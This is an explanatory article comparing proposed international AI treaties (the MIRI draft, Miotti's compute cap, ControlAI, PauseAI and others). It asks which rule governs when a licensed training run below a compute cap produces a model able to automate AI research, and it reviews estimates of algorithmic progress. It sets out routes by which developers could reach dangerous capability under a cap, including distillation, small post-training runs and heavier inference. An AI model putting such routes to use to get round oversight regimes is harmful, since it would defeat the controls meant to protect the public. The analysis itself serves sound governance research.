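# When AI training below a compute cap reaches a prohibited capability: which rule governs and who can order a halt

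## How can a permitted training run break a rule about dangerous capabilities?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups have proposed international agreements built around such a cap, because the most capable models have so far tended to come from the largest training runs. No such agreement is in force. Some of these proposals would let smaller runs go ahead under licence but require training to stop if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, however little computation the run has used. Because one rule limits computation and the other limits ability, a developer can stay well under the cap and still produce a model that breaks the capability rule.

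### Why the rules count computation

A developer trains a model by running it over large amounts of data while software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the run is the model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 chips for a week.

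A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts. The usual formula is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this formula to 809 language models. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.1 trillion tokens would need about 5×10^23 FLOP.

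As training compute grows, a model's prediction error has tended to fall, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Lower error usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubled the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark for language models. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance.

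Regulators also have practical reasons to measure computation. Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party, such as a data-centre operator, can confirm how much a developer used without seeing its code or data. Training also costs more as computation increases. At the prices they assumed, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect small firms. And large training runs need specialised chips that very few companies can make, so a government that can trace the chips has a fair chance of finding the runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

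Compute only loosely tracks error, error only loosely tracks capability, and capability only loosely tracks risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise recommend using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny and capability thresholds to trigger further safety measures. A treaty that bans training above a cap relies much more heavily on compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who support such a treaty, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but that no one can confidently predict this before training it.

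### Three layers of control

Their text is a complete example treaty of fifteen articles, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, published in November 2025. The treaty aims to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than humans. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would administer it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist.

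The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the CTB may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial large run. Scher and colleagues intend that limit mainly for models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. A treaty could not recall these models, but it could forbid large modifications to them.

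The licensed band lies below the cap, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The developer's government must report any run in this band in advance, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must approve the run in writing and check that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The CTB may then monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model.

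| Training computation | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by two inspectors, monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval and no oversight |

Other proposals set different thresholds. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, one proposal caps training at 10^25 FLOP, and two cap it at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25 upwards. The licensed range in those two spans a factor of a hundred, as in the MIRI draft, but its limits are a thousand times higher.

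The innermost layer is the capability tripwire, a stated ability or test result that triggers a halt no matter how much computation the developer used. The MIRI draft has only a loose version, which lets the CTB order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Unlike a tighter agreement, it doesn't specify which abilities or test scores would count.

### A licensed run that crosses the line

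Suppose a developer has approval to train a new model using 5×10^23 FLOP, half of a 10^24 cap. The whole budget is for initial training, so the lower limit on post-training does not apply. The inspectors have signed off, and every technique is on the approved list. On 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips working at half their rated speed, the run would last about twelve days. After seven days, at 3×10^23 FLOP, the monitoring body tests a checkpoint and finds that it crosses a tripwire for automating AI research.

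The developer has broken no compute rule. It has used less than a third of the compute the cap allows and has 2×10^23 FLOP left in its approved budget. Under the compute limits alone, it could train for another five days, but the tripwire requires it to stop now.

A model whose dangerous ability is AI research threatens the compute cap itself. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that running such a model could rapidly improve algorithms without another large training run, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the next dangerous model. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help build a model that does, or if someone could modify it into either kind of model.

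A training run below the cap can reach a prohibited capability partly because the people who set the cap had to guess. Scher and colleagues, who call their numbers best guesses, chose 10^24 because it is a little below the training compute of strong models of August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24) and below the level at which they expected danger from the algorithms of that time.

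Models trained with equal amounts of computation can also differ widely in capability, so a FLOP count alone is a poor guide to what an individual model can do. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer and period, and found that those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned computation into test performance 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient run of 3×10^23 FLOP in the example could match an inefficient one of about 1.2×10^25, twelve times the cap. The comparison is rough because the benchmark does not measure the ability to do AI research, and some of the spread may come from models that developers tuned for particular subjects.

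A fixed compute cap also allows more capable models over time, because methods and data improve. Published estimates put the rate of improvement anywhere between threefold and sixtyfold a year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that an upper limit on training compute will not pause AI development, even if the limit is below what developers commonly use. The MIRI draft aims to slow the improvement with a list of approved techniques and a ban on some AI research. It still predicts that models trained at the cap will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement takes effect.

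### When and where the crossing comes to light

When a run within its compute limit produces a model that meets a tripwire, the authorities' options depend on when they learn of this crossing. Discovery during the run, as in the example, is the most favourable case, because an order to pause can still prevent whatever the remaining 2×10^23 FLOP would have added. The order cannot undo the checkpoint that already meets the tripwire. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads many copies of a model across separate chips and saves numerous checkpoints.

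If instead nobody runs the decisive test until the twelve days are over, there is no training left to stop, and the problem becomes one of possession and use. The developer may offer to delete the model, but Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, because the largest openly available models fit into about one terabyte and a rival state could not be sure that every copy was gone. Running a model (inference) also takes far less hardware than training it. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Monitoring would therefore have to extend to far smaller installations, which is why both Barnett and the MIRI text put so much weight on stopping before a dangerous model exists.

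A crossing below 10^22 FLOP is even harder to detect, since no one outside the developer has to know about the run. Sixteen H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, can perform that much computation in about a week, and the MIRI draft lets a cluster of that size stay outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues report that models of this scale have appeared innocuous so far, but add that this could change. For the ability in the example to appear there, the computation it requires would have to fall thirtyfold, from 3×10^23 to 10^22 FLOP. A tripwire could formally apply to such a model, but no inspector would be there to test it. The same sixteen chips could also reach 5×10^23 FLOP if they ran at full speed for a year. That would be evasion, because the developer would have skipped the report and the approval, whereas a true crossing below 10^22 FLOP does not breach the compute rules.

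A model can also pass every test when its training ends and gain a prohibited capability later, for example through post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes around 1 per cent of the computation of the initial run, which is 5×10^21 FLOP for the model in the example. The MIRI draft defines post-training as a separate training run, so a modification of this size would fall below the 10^22 FLOP threshold. It would need no approval, and the list of approved techniques would not apply to it. The modified model might resemble one trained with 2.5×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, well above the cap. The 1 per cent figure dates from 2024, and developers now rely much more on post-training. Larger modifications would fall within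 the licensed band, where inspectors could see them.

The other route is heavier inference, which involves no training. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each problem, or have it try many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might then become as powerful as models above it. It also notes that gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation, and Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters that inspectors already watch. But a compute cap does not capture the change, because the model's parameters stay the same. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, finds that all of them use training compute to trigger duties and none attaches a duty to inference.

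This affects the tripwire as well as the cap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which deals with tests of hacking ability, points out that a threshold with no stated compute budget is implicitly permissive at higher compute. The checkpoint may fail when an inspector gives it an hour for each research task, then succeed when a user later gives it a week.

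## How quickly can better algorithms bring a dangerous capability under a fixed cap?

At published rates of algorithmic progress, a capability that needs ten times the compute cap when governments sign a treaty would fit under the cap about seven months to two years later. The calculation uses C₀, the computation the capability needs at signing, and g, the factor by which better methods and data reduce that need each year.

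computation needed after t years = C₀ ÷ g^t

The compute needed for a capability falls to a cap K after log(C₀ ÷ K) ÷ log(g) years. If a capability needs 10^25 FLOP at signing, that requirement must fall by a factor of 10 to fit under a cap of 10^24. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year, this takes log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. To fall below 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft requires no approval and no inspection, the requirement must fall by a factor of 1,000. The last column shows the same calculation for the model in the earlier example, which could automate AI research at 3×10^23 FLOP.

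| Reduction per year (g) | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP | From 3×10^23 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 6.7 months | 20 months | 10 months |

These dates assume that algorithmic progress continues at the same rate after signing and that the cap stays fixed, although a treaty could restrict research or lower the cap. Researchers disagree widely about g, and nobody knows C₀ for any dangerous capability.

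### How researchers estimate the rate

The figure of about 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted these results to a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data counts for more each year, and estimated the yearly increase. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a 2.8× improvement a year.

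They also estimated that the transformer, the 2017 network design that became standard for language models, was worth a 7.2-fold increase in computation (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. The study covers only initial training and stops in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still takes its range, 2× to 6× a year, from a study published in 2024.

Most older benchmarks are too easy for newer models to allow comparisons over long periods, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models. The paper estimates how much capability rises with compute alone from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used one recipe for all the sizes within a generation. It attributes the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms and data. Its central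 estimate is that this improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50. The estimate of compute's effect uses only twelve Llama models, and the result depends heavily on which are included. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

The figure of 60× comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided it into score levels. For each level, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less computation than any earlier model had, and drew a line through those points. The median slope was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Individual slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000×, and a few of the lines were drawn through only two models. After considering other research, Scher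 settled on 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, later reviewed all these estimates for the research group Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. The upper end of the 3× to 60× range that Barnett cites comes from one way of averaging Scher's data, and neither Scher nor Ho considers it the most likely value.

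### Why the estimates differ

The gap arises partly because the methods measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared prediction error after initial training. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, so they capture more kinds of improvement. But they can also exaggerate improvement, because developers tune new models for popular benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher also used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so a newer model may seem to need less training compute partly because it does more computation for each answer.

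A critic who replied to Scher suspected that the steep trend came from a few models trained with far more computation than they needed. When Scher removed two of them, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress, but still thought Scher's method overstated that progress.

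"This kind of progress" refers to catching up. Once one developer has reached a capability, others know it is possible, may find out how, and can use the first model's output as training data. Scher measured how quickly the computation needed to reach the capability falls after that point. The improvement that better algorithms alone would bring to the most capable models is much harder to measure, because that requires knowing what an older method would have achieved with today's computation, which nobody has tested.

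If a model above the cap already has the dangerous capability when the treaty is signed, the catch-up estimates apply and the time available may be short. If no model has it, developers below the cap must develop the capability without an existing model to copy. That would probably take longer, but no one has measured how much longer.

Data quality is another source of disagreement. Ho points out that a gain of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, even though their designs are fairly similar. Better training data could explain much of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on every combination of seven published training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the computation needed for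 the same performance 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. A developer might therefore gain more by preparing its data better than by changing its recipe, and inspectors who checked only the recipe would miss that gain.

Patel and Han found a combined improvement of only 1.57× a year, far below the other estimates. They tested public datasets but not synthetic data, which another model generates. Their runs were also very small, and some advances help only in large runs.

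Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same dependence on scale. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations cut the computation needed by less than half, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 8× to 29× within their experiments, and to several hundred when they extended the trend to a typical 2023 compute budget. They estimate that all the innovations from 2012 to 2023 reduced the computation needed by 2.1× a year. At that rate, the 10^25 capability would come under the 10^24 cap in 3.1 years.

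If they are right, a cap would itself slow algorithmic progress, because developers could no longer get the gains that appear only in larger runs. The dates for 10^22 FLOP in the table would also be too early, since improvements that help a lot at 10^24 FLOP may help less in a run a hundred times smaller. Ho gives this argument some weight but notes that it extends results from tiny models across several orders of magnitude. Ho also observes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

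### Jumps and shortcuts

All these rates are averages over several years, and a cap can fail much faster if an important advance arrives soon after signing. An advance as valuable as the transformer would cut the training compute needed from 10^25 to 1.4×10^24 FLOP. Ordinary progress at 3× a year would then bring it down to the cap in under four months, instead of the 2.1 years given in the table.

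Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent example. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A gain of that size would reduce the compute needed for the capability from 10^25 FLOP to the cap in one step.

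Reasoning ability came largely from post-training, which the estimates of g mostly miss because developers publish little about how much computation it uses. The only growth rate Ho found for post-training was an informal 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Yet the gains can be large. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. OpenAI may describe this differently.

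Distillation offers a more direct route under the cap. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model's FLOP count excludes the computation used to train the large one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. At that ratio, a developer could reproduce most of the capabilities of a 10^25 FLOP model with 3×10^23 FLOP, well inside the licensed band. Distillation passes on the larger model's capabilities but does not raise the limit of what developers can achieve. A treaty that stopped large runs early enough would therefore restrict what developers could distil, but it would not remove the models above 10^24 FLOP that people have already downloaded.

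Using more compute at inference can also make up for a smaller training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects more companies to reach the frontier if initial training stops being the bottleneck. Scher and the critic disagreed about whether the cost of inference would be a barrier. Scher cited a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, a trivial sum for many attackers. The critic replied that the cost of inference still matters for the hardest tasks models can do.

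### Existing models and the cap

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how performance that once required training above the cap can later be reached below it. Qwen2.5-72B took several times 10^24 FLOP to train, so the MIRI draft would have prohibited it. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation. By Scher's estimates, the newer model falls just below 10^24 FLOP, in the licensed band. It costs more to use because its answers are much longer.

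Other near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above the cap. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, developers could match these models under the cap after 1.3 and 1.5 years, respectively. At 10× a year, they could do so after seven and eight months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so any rate above about 2.1× a year would have brought R1's performance under the cap by December 2026. MIRI does not consider either model dangerous in the sense relevant to its treaty.

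Comparable figures for 2026 models are harder to give because developers often withhold the numbers behind them. The file size of leading open models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 does not reveal how much data developers used to train them. Scher's forecast for 2026 starts from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8×10^24 FLOP and appeared in September 2025. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted 3×10^23. Both figures are well inside the licensed band. Checking the forecasts would require a reliable compute estimate for the most efficient models of 2026.

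The largest runs have meanwhile moved further above the cap. Epoch AI reports that the computation used for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. A treaty would stop that growth but not algorithmic progress. If g is 10, the combined improvement would drop from the equivalent of a 50-fold increase in computation each year to a 10-fold increase.

### The cost of training and the cost of use

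Some widely quoted figures measure how quickly AI becomes cheaper to use. Scher cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price per token fell by 9×, 40× or 900× a year, depending on the level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by 5× to 10× a year, or by about 3× after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. None of these figures can be used as g in the formula, because a cap limits training computation.

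The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can move in opposite directions. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than would make the best use of the training compute, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the improvement in inference efficiency to distillation, and warns against treating the rate of that improvement, about 3× a year, as support for the similar figure for training.

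The falling cost of running models still matters after one reaches a dangerous capability. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If that lag holds for a dangerous capability, people could run a model that has it at home long before they could afford to train one.

### The unknown starting point

No published estimate shows how much computation a particular dangerous capability needs. The studies track text prediction or general benchmarks, not the ability to design a biological weapon or automate AI research, and the computation needed for those abilities may fall at a different rate. Progress is uneven even among ordinary skills. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a visual one.

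Scaling laws do not supply the missing number either, because they predict only a model's error and assume fixed algorithms and data. MIRI describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligent system with the methods available when the treaty begins. It also expects that a treaty could not take effect for one to two years. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a run at the cap on the treaty's first day would match a run of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP using the methods available when the treaty was drafted.

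An error in C₀ can matter more than the whole dispute over g. If negotiators estimate that a capability requires 10^25 FLOP but it requires only 5×10^23, a licensed developer could reach it on the day the treaty starts, even if algorithms never improve again.

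## Which rule governs under the published proposals?

The main proposals for limiting AI training do not expressly rank a compute limit against a capability rule, so the answer depends on how each text connects the two. In the earlier example, a developer has approval for a run of 5×10^23 FLOP, and at 3×10^23 FLOP a test shows that the model can automate AI research. Depending on the proposal, the model may be illegal, an international body may be free to pause the run, the developer may need further approval, or the run may continue.

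The proposals combine the two rules in three ways. Some use compute only to select models for testing, and the test results determine what happens next. Others prohibit a model that breaks either rule. The rest rely mainly on the compute cap, usually with some power to intervene below it.

### Compute selects the models and tests decide the outcome

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold but no cap, so a high FLOP count alone would never stop a run. A developer could train above the threshold as long as it passed audits of its model, security and management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. They or other public bodies would test models at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes "determine that a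 model poses unacceptable risk", the member states would have to make sure that its development paused.

Whether this treaty would stop the example run of 5×10^23 FLOP depends on the compute threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues leave to the institutes. The earlier proposals they review start regulating at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. If the institutes chose 10^21 or 10^23, they would already be testing the model, and a finding of unacceptable risk would lead to a pause. If they chose 10^24 or 10^25, nobody would have to test it. Tolga Bilge's proposal, one of those reviewed, would allow only an international laboratory to train above 10^23 FLOP, so a private run of this size would be illegal even before testing.

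The conditional treaty also does not settle doubtful cases. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies only if they determine that it does. An ambiguous test result meets neither condition, and such results may be common. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly but be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

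Heim and Koessler, who also want compute to serve only as a first filter, rule out capability tests for that role because regulators cannot run them easily or early in a model's development. Regulators could impose precautions based on compute alone, provided they could lift any that proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act as working broadly this way. A test result therefore overrides the compute threshold, but only for models that reach the testing stage.

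Scholefield and colleagues describe a framework convention, proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, that sets thresholds by level of risk instead of amount of compute. Above a "tolerable" level, only an international laboratory could develop a model. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could do so until adequate safeguards existed. This avoids any conflict between a compute rule and a capability rule, but someone would have to judge the risk of a training run before it started. Scher and colleagues settled for a compute cap because of this difficulty.

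The main weakness of a compute filter is that nobody has to examine a dangerous model below the threshold. *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, from Tech Policy Press, argues that a low-compute system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a high-compute model that stays in a laboratory. It adds that a compute trigger may encourage firms to favour efficient but less transparent models. *Can We Rely on Law*, a LessWrong post, accepts that people need rules fixed in advance, because predictability makes regulation tolerable, but points out that companies have repeatedly evaded export controls by staying just below the prohibited level.

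*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI on rules for new technologies, gives the example of the US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, imposed in October 2022. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit the limits and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The US government prohibited those chips too, but only a year later.

Defenders of the filter can answer that other metrics and laws could supplement the threshold, but these help only if somebody tests models below it. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes add other metrics. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and expect other AI laws to cover part of the risk from small ones. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the decisive test would happen only if the developer in the example chose to run it,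 and the treaty would not require the developer to act on the result.

### Either rule is enough to prohibit a model

A separate ban on dangerous capabilities would close this gap, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes one. Article II(1) of the draft prohibits AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Article II(2) requires governments to regulate systems at or above 10^21 FLOP, with safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Article II(4) prohibits human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", without mentioning compute.

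The run in the example is within the regulated range, so the developer must follow the safeguards. If the model also counts as highly dangerous, its development is illegal, because nothing in Article II(4) exempts a developer that has complied with the compute rules. Article III supports this reading, since it calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and states that dangerous systems will need less computation over time.

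Article XI lets each country regulate systems below both thresholds and add rules based on other criteria, including benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities. A government could write a precise tripwire for AI research and enforce it against the developer without breaching the treaty. The compute limits are a minimum standard, so complying with them would not exempt a developer from stricter national rules.

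It is harder to say whether the model in the example is "highly dangerous". Miotti defines human-level AI as matching people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", so a model that excels only at AI research may not count as human-level. The draft defines "dangerous" systems to include any that pose severe global or national security risks. Article II(4) bans "highly dangerous" systems, but the draft does not define that term or give a test for it. The agency that might decide would not exist until the parties had negotiated its creation.

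The two bans also cover different acts. Article II(1) prohibits development, use, possession and transfer, while Article II(4) prohibits only development and use. A developer that stopped on the seventh day and stored the checkpoint might therefore comply, but it could not legally keep an identical checkpoint from a run above the cap.

The advocacy group ControlAI comes closer to a priority rule in its policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Under this proposal, national regulators would license training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit certain capabilities, so that "even models operating below regulatory thresholds" do not engage in hazardous activities. One prohibition is headed "No AIs Improving AIs". The run in the example uses a twentieth of the licensing threshold, so it would not need a training licence, but the prohibition would still apply to its model.

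Even here the wording is open to dispute. ControlAI refers to both prohibited capabilities and prohibited behaviours, and the rule on AI research describes conduct, stating that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". A checkpoint that could automate research but has only been tested may not have broken this rule. Yet a broad reading would prohibit any model that produces training data for another model, which is a common practice. Much would depend on an AI Safety Board, which would define the capabilities that matter for licensing and could order the shutdown of a model.

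PauseAI (2024), a campaign for a worldwide halt, uses both compute and capability to define which systems it would restrict. It would allow developers to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or has capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". DeepSeek-V3, for example, stayed below the compute limit but was well beyond GPT-4, so it would count as more powerful on capability alone.

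The word "expected" makes this criterion a forecast. If the developer in the example foresaw a model better than GPT-4, it could not start training without a guarantee of safety, but if the model's ability came as a surprise, the run was legal when it began. PauseAI would require oversight during training and would bar the deployment of any model with dangerous capabilities, but it gives no rule for stopping a run under way. Scholefield and colleagues note that PauseAI considers capabilities hard to predict and this threshold potentially hard to enforce.

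The argument for two independent prohibitions is that the compute limit exists to prevent dangerous models, so obeying it should not make a dangerous model legal. Road law often works this way. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's example that "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although driving below 55 miles per hour can still be dangerous. Many countries have both rules, and a driver who causes a crash at 50 cannot use obeying the speed limit as a defence.

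But vague prohibitions have caused trouble in technology law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the Act covered people who shared a password with a partner or looked at social media at work. Prosecutors charged people for breaking websites' terms of service before the courts narrowed the law. In 2011, Nevada defined driverless cars so broadly that its rules covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law. A ban on "highly dangerous" AI, or on AI that improves AI, could also cover more than intended.

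General prohibitions can still work when an institution has time to define what they cover. The Sherman Antitrust Act declares combinations in restraint of trade illegal, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the antitrust law that grew from it as a success achieved without a proxy. But courts had decades to work out the law's limits, while inspectors in the example would have only the five days left in the run. For an international halt, a general ban would need at least a few agreed tests.

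A licensee can also complain of unfair treatment if it submitted its code and data, used only approved techniques and stayed under the compute cap, then learned after seven days that its model was illegal. In ControlAI's system, the regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. Such penalties are hard to justify if the developer could not have foreseen the result. They also discourage testing, because a developer that doesn't run the test won't find out that it has broken the ban.

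However, approving a compute budget does not mean approving whatever capabilities the run produces. This justifies stopping the run when a test finds a prohibited capability, but it does not justify punishing the developer for what it did before the test. A law could require a halt as soon as the capability is found and penalize the developer only if it continues or hides the result. Neither Miotti nor ControlAI makes this distinction.

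### The cap comes first, with some discretion below it

Other proposals put the cap first on the grounds that tests may not find every danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of. A compute limit doesn't require a list of dangers, and it applies before a dangerous capability emerges.

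Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore use capability tests to adjust the compute limit, not to stop individual runs. If broad tests showed that a model had reached a given level of ability with less computation than earlier models had needed, regulators could change the limit, leaving a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible initial ceiling, the developer in the example could continue. The test result would affect its run only if regulators lowered the limit far enough before the run ended.

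This is the clearest case of a compute limit prevailing over a known capability. Tests may miss unknown dangers, which is a reason to keep the limit. But in the example the test has found a known danger, and the possibility that it missed others doesn't justify ignoring that result.

The MIRI draft is less rigid. Article IV(2)(e), its clause on "worrisome" capabilities, lets the CTB pause "a training run or class of training runs" until the CTB considers it safe to proceed. The checkpoint in the example would almost certainly qualify, because Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone creates general AI systems that could automate AI research. But the CTB "can" order a pause and is not required to. The capability rule therefore overrides the approval only if the CTB acts. Otherwise, the developer may use the rest of its approved budget.

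The draft does not define "worrisome" and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written. It provides for tests of models trained in the licensed band, but the notes to Article IV present these tests mainly as a way to follow trends and adjust the FLOP thresholds.

The pause power may also exclude runs below 10^22 FLOP. It appears in the paragraph on monitored runs, and the next paragraph allows smaller runs "without oversight or approval from the CTB". An order against a "class of training runs" might cover them, but the text is unclear on this.

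This discretion makes the outcome hard to predict. A developer cannot tell which result would stop its run, and a rival government might suspect that a halt order served commercial interests. The CTB could also hesitate, since no rule forces it to decide. A fixed list of tests would omit unknown dangers, and developers could aim to score just below its limits. The MIRI draft has only the open clause. Adding a short list of results that always require a pause, while keeping the open clause for everything else, would address much of the trouble with both approaches.

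### Can an approved run breach the MIRI draft?

The MIRI draft also does not make clear whether the developer's own government must stop the run if the CTB does nothing. Under Article I, governments must not permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A model that automates AI research plausibly advances toward it, but the inspectors have approved the run and no pause order exists.

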